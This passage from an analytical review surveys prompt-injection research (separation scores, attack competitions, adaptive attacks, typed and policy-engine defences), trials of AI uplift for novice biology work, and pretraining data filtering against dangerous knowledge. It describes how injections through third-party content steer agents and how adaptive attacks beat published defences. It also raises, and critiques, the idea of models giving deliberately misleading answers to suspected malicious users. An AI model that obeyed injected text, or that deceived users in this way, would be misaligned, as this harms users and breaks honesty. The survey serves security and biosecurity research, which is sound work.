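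The error rate is above zero only if the representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap. Raw embeddings do overlap, since Pant and colleagues found that between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages. But the network computes tool calls from deeper representations, after many layers have combined each token with its position and the markers around it. Those layers could in principle separate trusted and untrusted text completely, but Pant and colleagues assume that they don't. They list this among the assumptions that the main result does not need, although both the error result for deeper representations and the proof of the main theorem rely on it.

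The evidence for overlap in the deeper layers is weak. Pant and colleagues compared system prompts with user messages inside Llama 3.1 8B, using maximum mean discrepancy. The discrepancy was about 0.61 at the input, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31, and they took this to mean that the model never fully separates the two. However, this statistic does not measure total variation (TV), and two groups of points can lie close together without overlapping. The test also compared different texts, when the relevant comparison is the same text in a trusted and an untrusted role.

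The proof's final step also has a gap. It goes from "training does not guarantee the same decision on a new wording" to "the decision differs on that wording", which doesn't follow. A network could behave correctly on every wording even if no one could establish that from a finite set of examples. The argument about finite training also applies to any learned system with more possible inputs than training examples, including systems that don't process language.

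A model can meet the definition of semantic-faithful control and still be highly vulnerable to injection. One example is a model that obeys every command in every email, however the sender encoded it.

The remaining claim is about guarantees. "Not perfect" could mean a failure rate of one in two or one in a billion, and only measurement can settle how often real models fail. When Pant and colleagues tried five known attack techniques on two small models, both models refused all the harmful requests, and only the length and wording of their replies changed. The 1% in the worked example is also a poor guide to risk. It overstates the risk because most misjudged items would contain no command, but it also understates it because an attacker would search for the exceptions.

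### Separation scores

Zverev and colleagues measured the weakness without using attacks. Their separation score for a model g is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

where s is the task, d is the data, x is an extra request called a probe, and D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ. If the model behaves the same way wherever the probe appears, the score is zero.

The practical score uses probes whose answers are easy to spot. In one test, the model had to judge the sentiment of a product review that ended by asking for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appeared in the output, the model had answered a question it should only have analysed. The score is the share of probes that the model does not answer when they are in the data, out of those it answers when they are in the instructions.

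On 9,160 such examples, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, and a carefully chosen prompt raised that to 95.3%. But GPT-4 had helped to write the test, and even with that prompt it failed on hundreds of examples. Fine-tuning raised the average for the seven other models from 37.5% to 95.5%. But it also reduced the share of probes they answered when they should have, from 67.8% to 50.0%, so part of the gain came from following fewer instructions of any kind.

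These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the basic test was harsh because it put the data in the user's turn, where developers train models to follow instructions. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested newer models and found a related confusion in the opposite direction. It gave 20 models pasted text to edit, with a casual remark from the user typed underneath. Each model worked the remark into the edited text between 7.7% and 66.7% of the time. One model, editing a technical question, turned "I barely slept last night" into a clause about a sleepless night.

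Explicit markers around the pasted text cut the rate from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates fell to zero when the prompt also told the models to leave out anything outside the markers. So current models can use a boundary quite well when the prompt includes one and nobody is trying to subvert it.

### Attack competitions and benchmarks

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a harder test, with determined attackers. In a public competition, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate policies, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Injections through third-party content worked much better than direct requests. For breaches of confidentiality, injections succeeded 29.8% of the time and direct requests 7.8%. In a later test with a selected set of attacks, ten queries were enough to produce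 a violation for nearly every targeted behaviour on most models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a more demanding competition, run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and British and American government institutes. To succeed in most of the 41 scenarios, an attacker had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

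Those rates may overstate real-world risk, because the attackers could see the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages real attackers seldom have. They may also understate it, because they count beginners' failed experiments and a good attack can be reused. The 44 attacks in the final test set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

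All the tested models are networks of broadly the kind the inseparability proof covers, yet the best and worst differed seventeenfold. Dziemian and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance, and thought the developer's training recipe mattered more. Training evidently changes the odds of a successful attack a great deal, although it cannot guarantee resistance.

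Repeated attacks often succeed even against the stronger models. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Anthropic reported that an adaptive attack tool made by Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would be about 99%. It is presumably lower because some targets resist almost every attempt while others fail quickly. Outside testing of this sort is becoming part of the release process. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a Gray Swan injection test and a public bug bounty among its checks on a new open-weight model.

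For the newest models, how often attacks succeed depends heavily on what the attacker wants. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, to compare attacks on the usual fixed targets with "near-target" attacks, which aim for a wrong outcome close to the one the user asked for. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded within one try and within three.

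| Model | Fixed target, one try | Fixed target, three tries | Near target, one try | Near target, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 10.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 16.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 13.1 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2 | 5.9 | 16.4 | 32.2 |

The problem looks nearly solved on fixed targets, but the near-target results suggest that models have learned to recognise typical injections, which are obviously unrelated to the task, better than they have learned to keep data from steering them. In separate language tasks, 4.1% of attacks with harmful targets succeeded against Claude Opus 5, compared with 19.2% of attacks whose targets were merely incorrect, though an incorrect outcome may do less damage than a harmful one.

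Even attacks that rarely succeed can make a model worse at the user's tasks. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language-model judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, averaged over the models tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better, at 8.4%, but its score on the user's tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 3.2%, but a spending cap had cut its runs short, so the figure is weak evidence of robustness.

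### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to mark the untrusted text and tell the model to treat it as data. This worked well on Panthi and colleagues' innocent remarks but does little against attackers. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), marking lowered the attack success rate from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1, and left it at about 17% for Kimi K2.5.

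More elaborate defences that train the model or screen its inputs have a poor record once attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. According to Narisetty and colleagues, adaptive attacks beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. In the same study, paid human competitors attacked five defences, and an attack counted as a win only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's.

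The remaining options change the structure of the system. *ASIDE* (2025) gives each token a different embedding depending on whether it belongs to the instructions or the data. The application assigns these roles, so an email's sender cannot forge them. The paper evaluates the method with Zverev and colleagues' separation score and two measures of how useful the model remains. Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as an example of the separation their theorem calls for, but it seems to fall short of that. Reliable labels solve the detector's problem of telling where a token came from, but the labelled data still passes through the same attention layers, and the network still has to learn not to obey it. Developers also have to build the separate embeddings into the model during training, so a company that rents access to someone else's model cannot add them.

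Typed interfaces provide a narrower guarantee. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) split an agent into two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and can pass only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list to a privileged model, which takes the actions. For example, if the quarantined model passes on a product review as a rating from 0 to 10, no wording in the review can give the privileged model new instructions, because the rating cannot contain a command.

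In their three case studies, attacks succeeded against the undefended agents 31.7%, 63.0% and 98.9% of the time, and the split reduced all three rates to zero. It didn't reduce performance on online shopping or calendar scheduling, but it lowered the agent's success rate at fixing software bugs from 68.3% to 45.0%, because a bug report's explanation doesn't fit into line numbers and categories. Somebody also has to design the list of permitted values for each job, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable trial and error to find one for bug fixing. The method also doesn't prevent deception, since a dishonest review can still lead the quarantined model to give a bad product ten out of ten.

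A policy engine outside the model lets it propose any action but checks each one against fixed rules before carrying it out. Narisetty and colleagues survey several of these systems. One, CaMeL, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and blocked every injection covered by its threat model. It used nearly three times as many tokens. Another, Progent, cut attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% in its developers' own tests.

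These figures mostly come from fixed sets of attacks, which also made earlier defences look strong. Narisetty and colleagues therefore designed an attack around Progent's rules. Progent had reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is mildly encouraging, but they used one small model and one hand-written attack template.

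Policy engines are better at blocking forbidden actions than at preventing information leaks. They also don't stop an agent that has permission to email a client from sending the client something false. And they depend on somebody knowing which text to trust. Most treat the user's own message as trusted, which is a mistake if the user has pasted in a stranger's text.

### Text training or current architecture

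Pant and colleagues exempt three kinds of design from their theorem: separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention that blocks untrusted text from reaching control decisions, and policy engines outside the network. A developer could build any of these around a model trained on human writing, so to that extent the flaw comes from the current architecture. Text training also contributes, because a model that has learned from human writing how requests lead to responses will recognise a request wherever it appears, and post-training then rewards it for complying.

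The alternatives avoid the problem to different degrees. An agent trained from scratch by RL doesn't take instructions in words, so an email can't instruct it, although adversarial play against Go programs shows that hostile inputs can mislead such a system in other ways. Messages can't rewrite the guardrail costs in LeCun's planner, but a false message could still corrupt the planner's estimate of the state of the world, much as a dishonest review can get through a typed interface. If people set the planner's tasks in English, some component would also have to decide which English text is the task. A non-agentic predictor could give a corrupted answer, but it has no tools to act on it.

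Jacob and colleagues built something close to a collection of narrow services that exchange only structured data, so their results give a rough idea of how much performance such a design loses. The agent lost no successes where numbers and fixed choices could carry the information, and about a third of them where the task depended on free text. Any system that takes instructions in ordinary language and acts on what strangers write will need some protection of this kind, however it was trained. For this hazard, the disadvantage of language models is that they usually take in instructions and data through the same channel, and developers may have to give up some performance to separate them.

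The UK National Cyber Security Centre warns in a 2025 blog post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, and that there may never be a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. It advises developers to assume that outsiders can always trick a model into misusing its access, and to use ordinary software to limit what the model can do when that happens. The Centre suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

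## Trials of whether language models help novices misuse biology

In misuse, unlike in prompt injection, the user intends the harm. Biology causes the most concern because a single successful attack could kill a great many people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warning that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

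This warning rests on the claim that a general model gives anyone an expert's dual-use knowledge on request, meaning knowledge useful for both legitimate work and serious harm. The risk depends on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. Early sceptics expected very little uplift because they thought a model could only repeat what a search engine would find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risk, told Transformer that typing a question and getting a synthesised answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing to find them. Researchers can test for uplift by comparing beginners who have only the internet with beginners who also have language models.

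### Knowledge and hands-on skill

People can write explicit knowledge down, so a model can learn it from text. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to document or teach. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes three usual kinds: expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, muscle memory, and know-how spread across a team.

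Jia and colleagues at SecureBio think it more useful to rank skills by how long they take to learn. Simple manual techniques take days with a teacher and weeks without one. Running a whole procedure in order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills, so a beginner's inexperience protects the public less than many people assume. They cite the large numbers of students and amateurs who learn basic lab work every year. Most of those students have teachers, though, so we can't infer from the numbers how quickly somebody would learn alone.

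A language model is easier for a beginner to use than most narrow tools. A reporter for Transformer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's public database and soon got lost in the results. A chatbot takes questions in plain English and explains its answers. Much of that convenience comes from training on text, even if the model has the dangerous knowledge because it is general-purpose.

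### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest test so far. Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience for eight weeks of four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers run alongside a model to block dangerous exchanges. Both groups first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The participants were new to lab work, but half came from biological fields. About four in five were undergraduates.

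Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the creation of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot replicate on its own. They received a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was whether participants completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus.

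Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (risk ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The differences on individual tasks were not significant either, but the group with models did slightly better on four of the five.

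| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The best evidence of uplift comes from cell culture, where 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But excluding people who attended fewer sessions weakens random assignment's protection against bias, and comparing more tasks makes it more likely that one difference will look significant by chance.

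People who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture. People with and without models both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy culture looks like and how to handle it. Between the second week and the last, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

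The trial was easier than a real attempt at misuse in that the laboratory and its materials were already there and participants did the steps as separate tasks. It was harder in that participants could not ask another person for help or study outside the sessions, and they had only eight weeks.

### Why nine successes leave a wide interval

A risk ratio based on four successes and five is very sensitive to luck. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.18 instead of 0.79, and the headline would have been that models helped. The usual approximation for the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

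SE = √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

where a and b are the numbers of successes in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. With 4 of 77 and 5 of 76, this comes to about 0.65, and nearly all of it is due to the terms 1/4 and 1/5. To get a 95% interval, a statistician divides and multiplies the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.65), or about 3.6. The result is roughly 0.22 to 2.83, close to the interval that Hong and colleagues calculated by a method better suited to small counts. With the same success rates and ten times as many participants, the interval would be about 0.53 to 1.18.

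The team had expected more people to finish, and planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) forecast 12% and 27%. At the internet group's success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against the very large effect that many experts expected, but poor evidence that there was no effect.

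Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they registered in advance.

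The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of these steps, the share of people who got that far was larger in the group with models than in the group without. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a small early lead can show up many times. The results do suggest that models helped people get started.

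### Tests on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on questions and computer tasks that involved no lab work. The study came mainly from Scale AI, an American AI company, and SecureBio. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer computer tasks, typically one each, with up to 13 hours allowed for some tasks.

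Zhang and colleagues report that novices' accuracy, after adjustment, rose from about 5% without a language model to over 17% with one, a factor of about 3.4. They also report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that interval is for an odds ratio, so 4.16 is best read as an increase in the odds of a correct answer. The effect is large either way, though a handful of people gave most of the written answers.

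One of the tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of 322 questions about why experiments go wrong and how to fix them. Candidates must pick every true statement from a list and no false ones, which makes guessing hard. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. The experts could not use models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result does not show that novices with models know more than virologists.

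Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, assisted novices scored 25.3% and a model alone scored 49.2%. The novices seem to have lost much of the benefit of the models' advice by rejecting correct answers or asking the wrong questions. There were exceptions, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

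The study also casts doubt on the safeguards of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past these safeguards. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, but refusals clearly did not stop many people.

### How both results can hold

Novices' lack of manual skill does not fully explain why models helped them less in the laboratory than on the tests. A novice's chance of success is k × h, where k is the chance of arriving at a workable plan and h is the chance of then carrying it out. If models multiplied k by four and left h unchanged, the chance of success would still be four times as high. But Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate makes more than a 2.6-fold increase unlikely, so models must have improved k much less in the laboratory than on the tests.

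Part of the reason may be that the internet group did fairly well at planning. If people with a search engine find a workable plan half the time, no assistant can more than double k. The lab tasks were common techniques with plenty of published guidance, and participants had weeks to find it, while the test questions were meant to be hard. One of the computer tasks fits this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues gave everybody the key scientific paper for a long virology problem, the advantage of having a model disappeared. Novices scored 58.2% without a model and 53.4% with one. The task also had flaws, including some refusals by the models and an instruction missing from the participants' version.

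The other likely reason is that the models gave bad advice. A wrong answer that would affect only one question on a written test can ruin every later step in a laboratory, and a novice may not discover the mistake for days.

### Wrong advice in the transcripts

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by a team from SecureBio and the think-tank RAND, re-examines the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It looks closely at the DNA assembly task, which began with a puzzle that needed no lab work. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set and a method for joining them. A language model ought to be useful for this sort of problem.

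In the original data, 12 of the 56 people with models who had requested the correct pieces completed the task, a success rate of 21%. This rate may understate their hands-on skill, because many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that, in their final attempt, only 29 had used a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked. Since 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%.

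The figure is an upper estimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. It also describes only the group with models, and the internet group had to make the same choice. Hong and colleagues report that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, though the group with models made its first requests sooner.

Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied the history of bioweapons programmes, told the newspaper that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could exploit this by giving malicious users misleading answers, which waste their time, instead of refusals, which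 prompt them to look elsewhere. A developer who did this would also mislead any legitimate researcher whose question looked suspicious.

Whether novices will keep failing depends largely on why they failed. A lack of hands-on skill would probably hold them back for some time, even with much better models. But if the models gave wrong advice, developers are already trying to fix that for ordinary scientific users, and each improvement also helps people with bad intentions.

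### Newer models and developers' thresholds

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes found in the transcripts and cope better with badly written prompts, and they conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much more. Sixty people with models got as far as requesting materials for DNA assembly. If perfect advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, roughly doubling the success rate. This estimate is generous because some of the extra people would have been weaker in the laboratory. Those who succeeded would still have had to produce the virus, a step at which most participants failed.

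Test scores have risen as well. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of whether agents can interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. This test should reveal more about practical troubleshooting than written questions do, but it measures how well agents perform alone, not how well beginners perform with their help.

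People with training may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and catch more errors. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic found that PhD-level biologists using its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than biologists who had only the internet. Every plan still contained an error that would have made it fail. The models also tended to encourage experts' unworkable ideas, so even an expert could lose time by relying on one.

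Developers set thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards, and they have strengthened safeguards before the evidence is settled. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all increased their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own tests on novices contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 still treats weapons help for people with basic training as a separate threat.

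The Active Site trial did not demonstrate uplift on its main measure, but its interval reached 2.62, so it could not rule out a substantial amount either. Showing that uplift can't be ruled out is much easier than demonstrating it. A developer who waits for a significant result before adding safeguards might therefore wait too long. But a developer who acts on test scores alone may be responding to an ability that novices can't yet use.

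Luca Righetti, another senior author of the trial, discusses this problem in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. When models scored below experts on biology tests, developers could use those scores to help rule out serious risk. Models now beat experts on most such tests, so a high score no longer shows whether a model poses a serious risk. Trials with people are slow. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests can be trusted. He accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

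Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models yet. Torres told Hindustan Times that the newer models seem less likely to produce the plausible but wrong DNA sequences that misled participants in 2025.

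## Experiments on separating dangerous knowledge from general ability

Because a language model bundles its skills together, somebody who needs one harmless skill receives a system that also has harmful ones. A person who wants help with a spreadsheet uses the same weights as a person with questions about viruses. A company that hosts its own model can refuse some requests, but the harmful ability is still in the weights, and a jailbreak or further training may bring it out. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe the result as an all-or-nothing choice for developers, who can either offer a dual-use skill to everybody or withhold it from the people who need it.

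Dangerous knowledge might be an unavoidable part of general ability, or models might have it only because developers train them on nearly everything people have written. Researchers can test this by removing dangerous text from the training data and measuring what else the model loses.

### Filtering the text before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without text related to biological threats. Their simplest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a final stage that concentrated on specialised and high-quality text. A less strict version used a small classifier to recheck the final-stage documents that the blocklist had caught, and restored nearly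 half of them. The filtering required less than 1% more computation.

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but overlap with what a weapon-maker would need to know. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing would score 25%. They therefore discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also built a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

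The filtered models also resisted retraining, which matters most for open-weight models because anybody can modify them. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of training on harmful text. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles the network's processing of harmful material. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not undo the effects of filtering.

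The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so a lack of computing power would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think a lack of good training material might, since the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. But they are guessing from that figure how hard it would be to assemble more dangerous material, and a government or a well-funded group could afford to spend far more.

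Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a cut of one third because they count only the part above the 25% that guessing would earn:

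1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The calculation is reasonable, but the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above guessing, so it had little knowledge to lose. The filter caused no significant drop on the harmless tests. When Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, performance fell mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology. They describe the model's size only as "medium" and did not test whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

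Identifying the dangerous text was difficult. One classifier performed best on Chen and colleagues' artificial test documents, but adding it to the filter slightly raised the model's score on the harmful questions. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

Some developers already filter their pretraining data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the data for its open-weight model, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly do this work but are "incredibly secretive" about it. Outsiders cannot tell whether a commercial filter works as well as the published ones unless they know what the company removed and how it checked the effect.

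### Finer filters and removable modules

Filtering out whole documents wastes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier has a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests removing individual tokens instead, with the aim of removing medical knowledge while keeping biology. Medicine was a stand-in for a dangerous subject because the models, at 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities.

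The researchers measured the slowdown from filtering by dividing the computing used to train a filtered model by the computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold when they filtered documents and more than 7,000-fold when they filtered tokens. That model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did slightly worse in biology, but not measurably worse in other subjects.

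A 7,000-fold slowdown may not be enough for frontier models, because their developers use vastly more computing than this experiment did. If the slowdown stopped growing at 7,000, a filtered model trained with a million times as much computing as the experiment used would still predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 140 times as much. The slowdown did grow with the size of the model, which is the main reason to expect filtering to remain useful, but the models tested were too small to show whether it would grow fast enough.

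Rathi and Radford tested whether a model has to understand a danger in order to refuse to help with it, which is one worry about filtering. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had never seen the medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. It apparently only had to recognize that a subject was unfamiliar. The model trained on document-filtered data did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

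A more ambitious approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but confines it to a part of the network that developers can remove. Shilov and colleagues tested this on biology, using a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Text labelled as biology could change only a reserved set of weights, which the researchers set to zero after training. Retraining the model to its original level in biology took 92 million tokens, about the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model that had learned biology normally and then undergone a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million. The approach took about 6% more computing to reach the same level of general knowledge.

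Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their network has a core that is always on and a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are switched on,

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where Eᵢ is the core or one of the modules and mᵢ is 1 or 0. With four modules there are sixteen possible combinations, so one training run could in principle give a hospital the virology module and a security firm the cybersecurity one. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out from the start.

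These modules also cope better than filtering with missing labels. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, a filtered model performed as well on the supposedly removed subjects as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. With the modules switched off, performance matched an ordinary model after 60% of its training, so much of the knowledge remained. Their test of retraining was also mild, using about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. They have not yet tested how post-training affects the separation, and instruction tuning or RL could erode it.

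Dangerous factual knowledge seems to accompany general ability more because of the choice of training data than because general systems must have it. Every public experiment with known model sizes used models far smaller than the ones companies sell, but the trends with size are favourable.

### What a filtered model can look up

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

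How much this matters depends on what people can find on their own. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an agent would add little by finding a dangerous paper through a web search, since its user could find the paper the same way. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a beginner may not know which paper to search for or how to apply it, and an agent could help with both.

The same property would let a company that hosts its model keep dual-use material out of the weights and in a database that it connects to the model only for vetted users. The company could later disconnect the database, which is much easier than removing knowledge from a trained model.

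### Skills that follow from general competence

Filtering works best on knowledge that appears in few documents and that nobody could work out from the remaining documents, such as the details of a particular virus experiment. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works less well on tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, because a model needs no precise facts to display them. They point to experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack.

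Dangerous skills are also difficult to filter out, because a model may build one from harmless parts. Hacking is the clearest example. Finding a vulnerability means reading code closely and noticing where it does something its programmer did not intend, which is also how people debug software. A developer could delete every hacking tutorial from the training data and still have a model that reads code very well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two relevant questions as unresolved: whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, and whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

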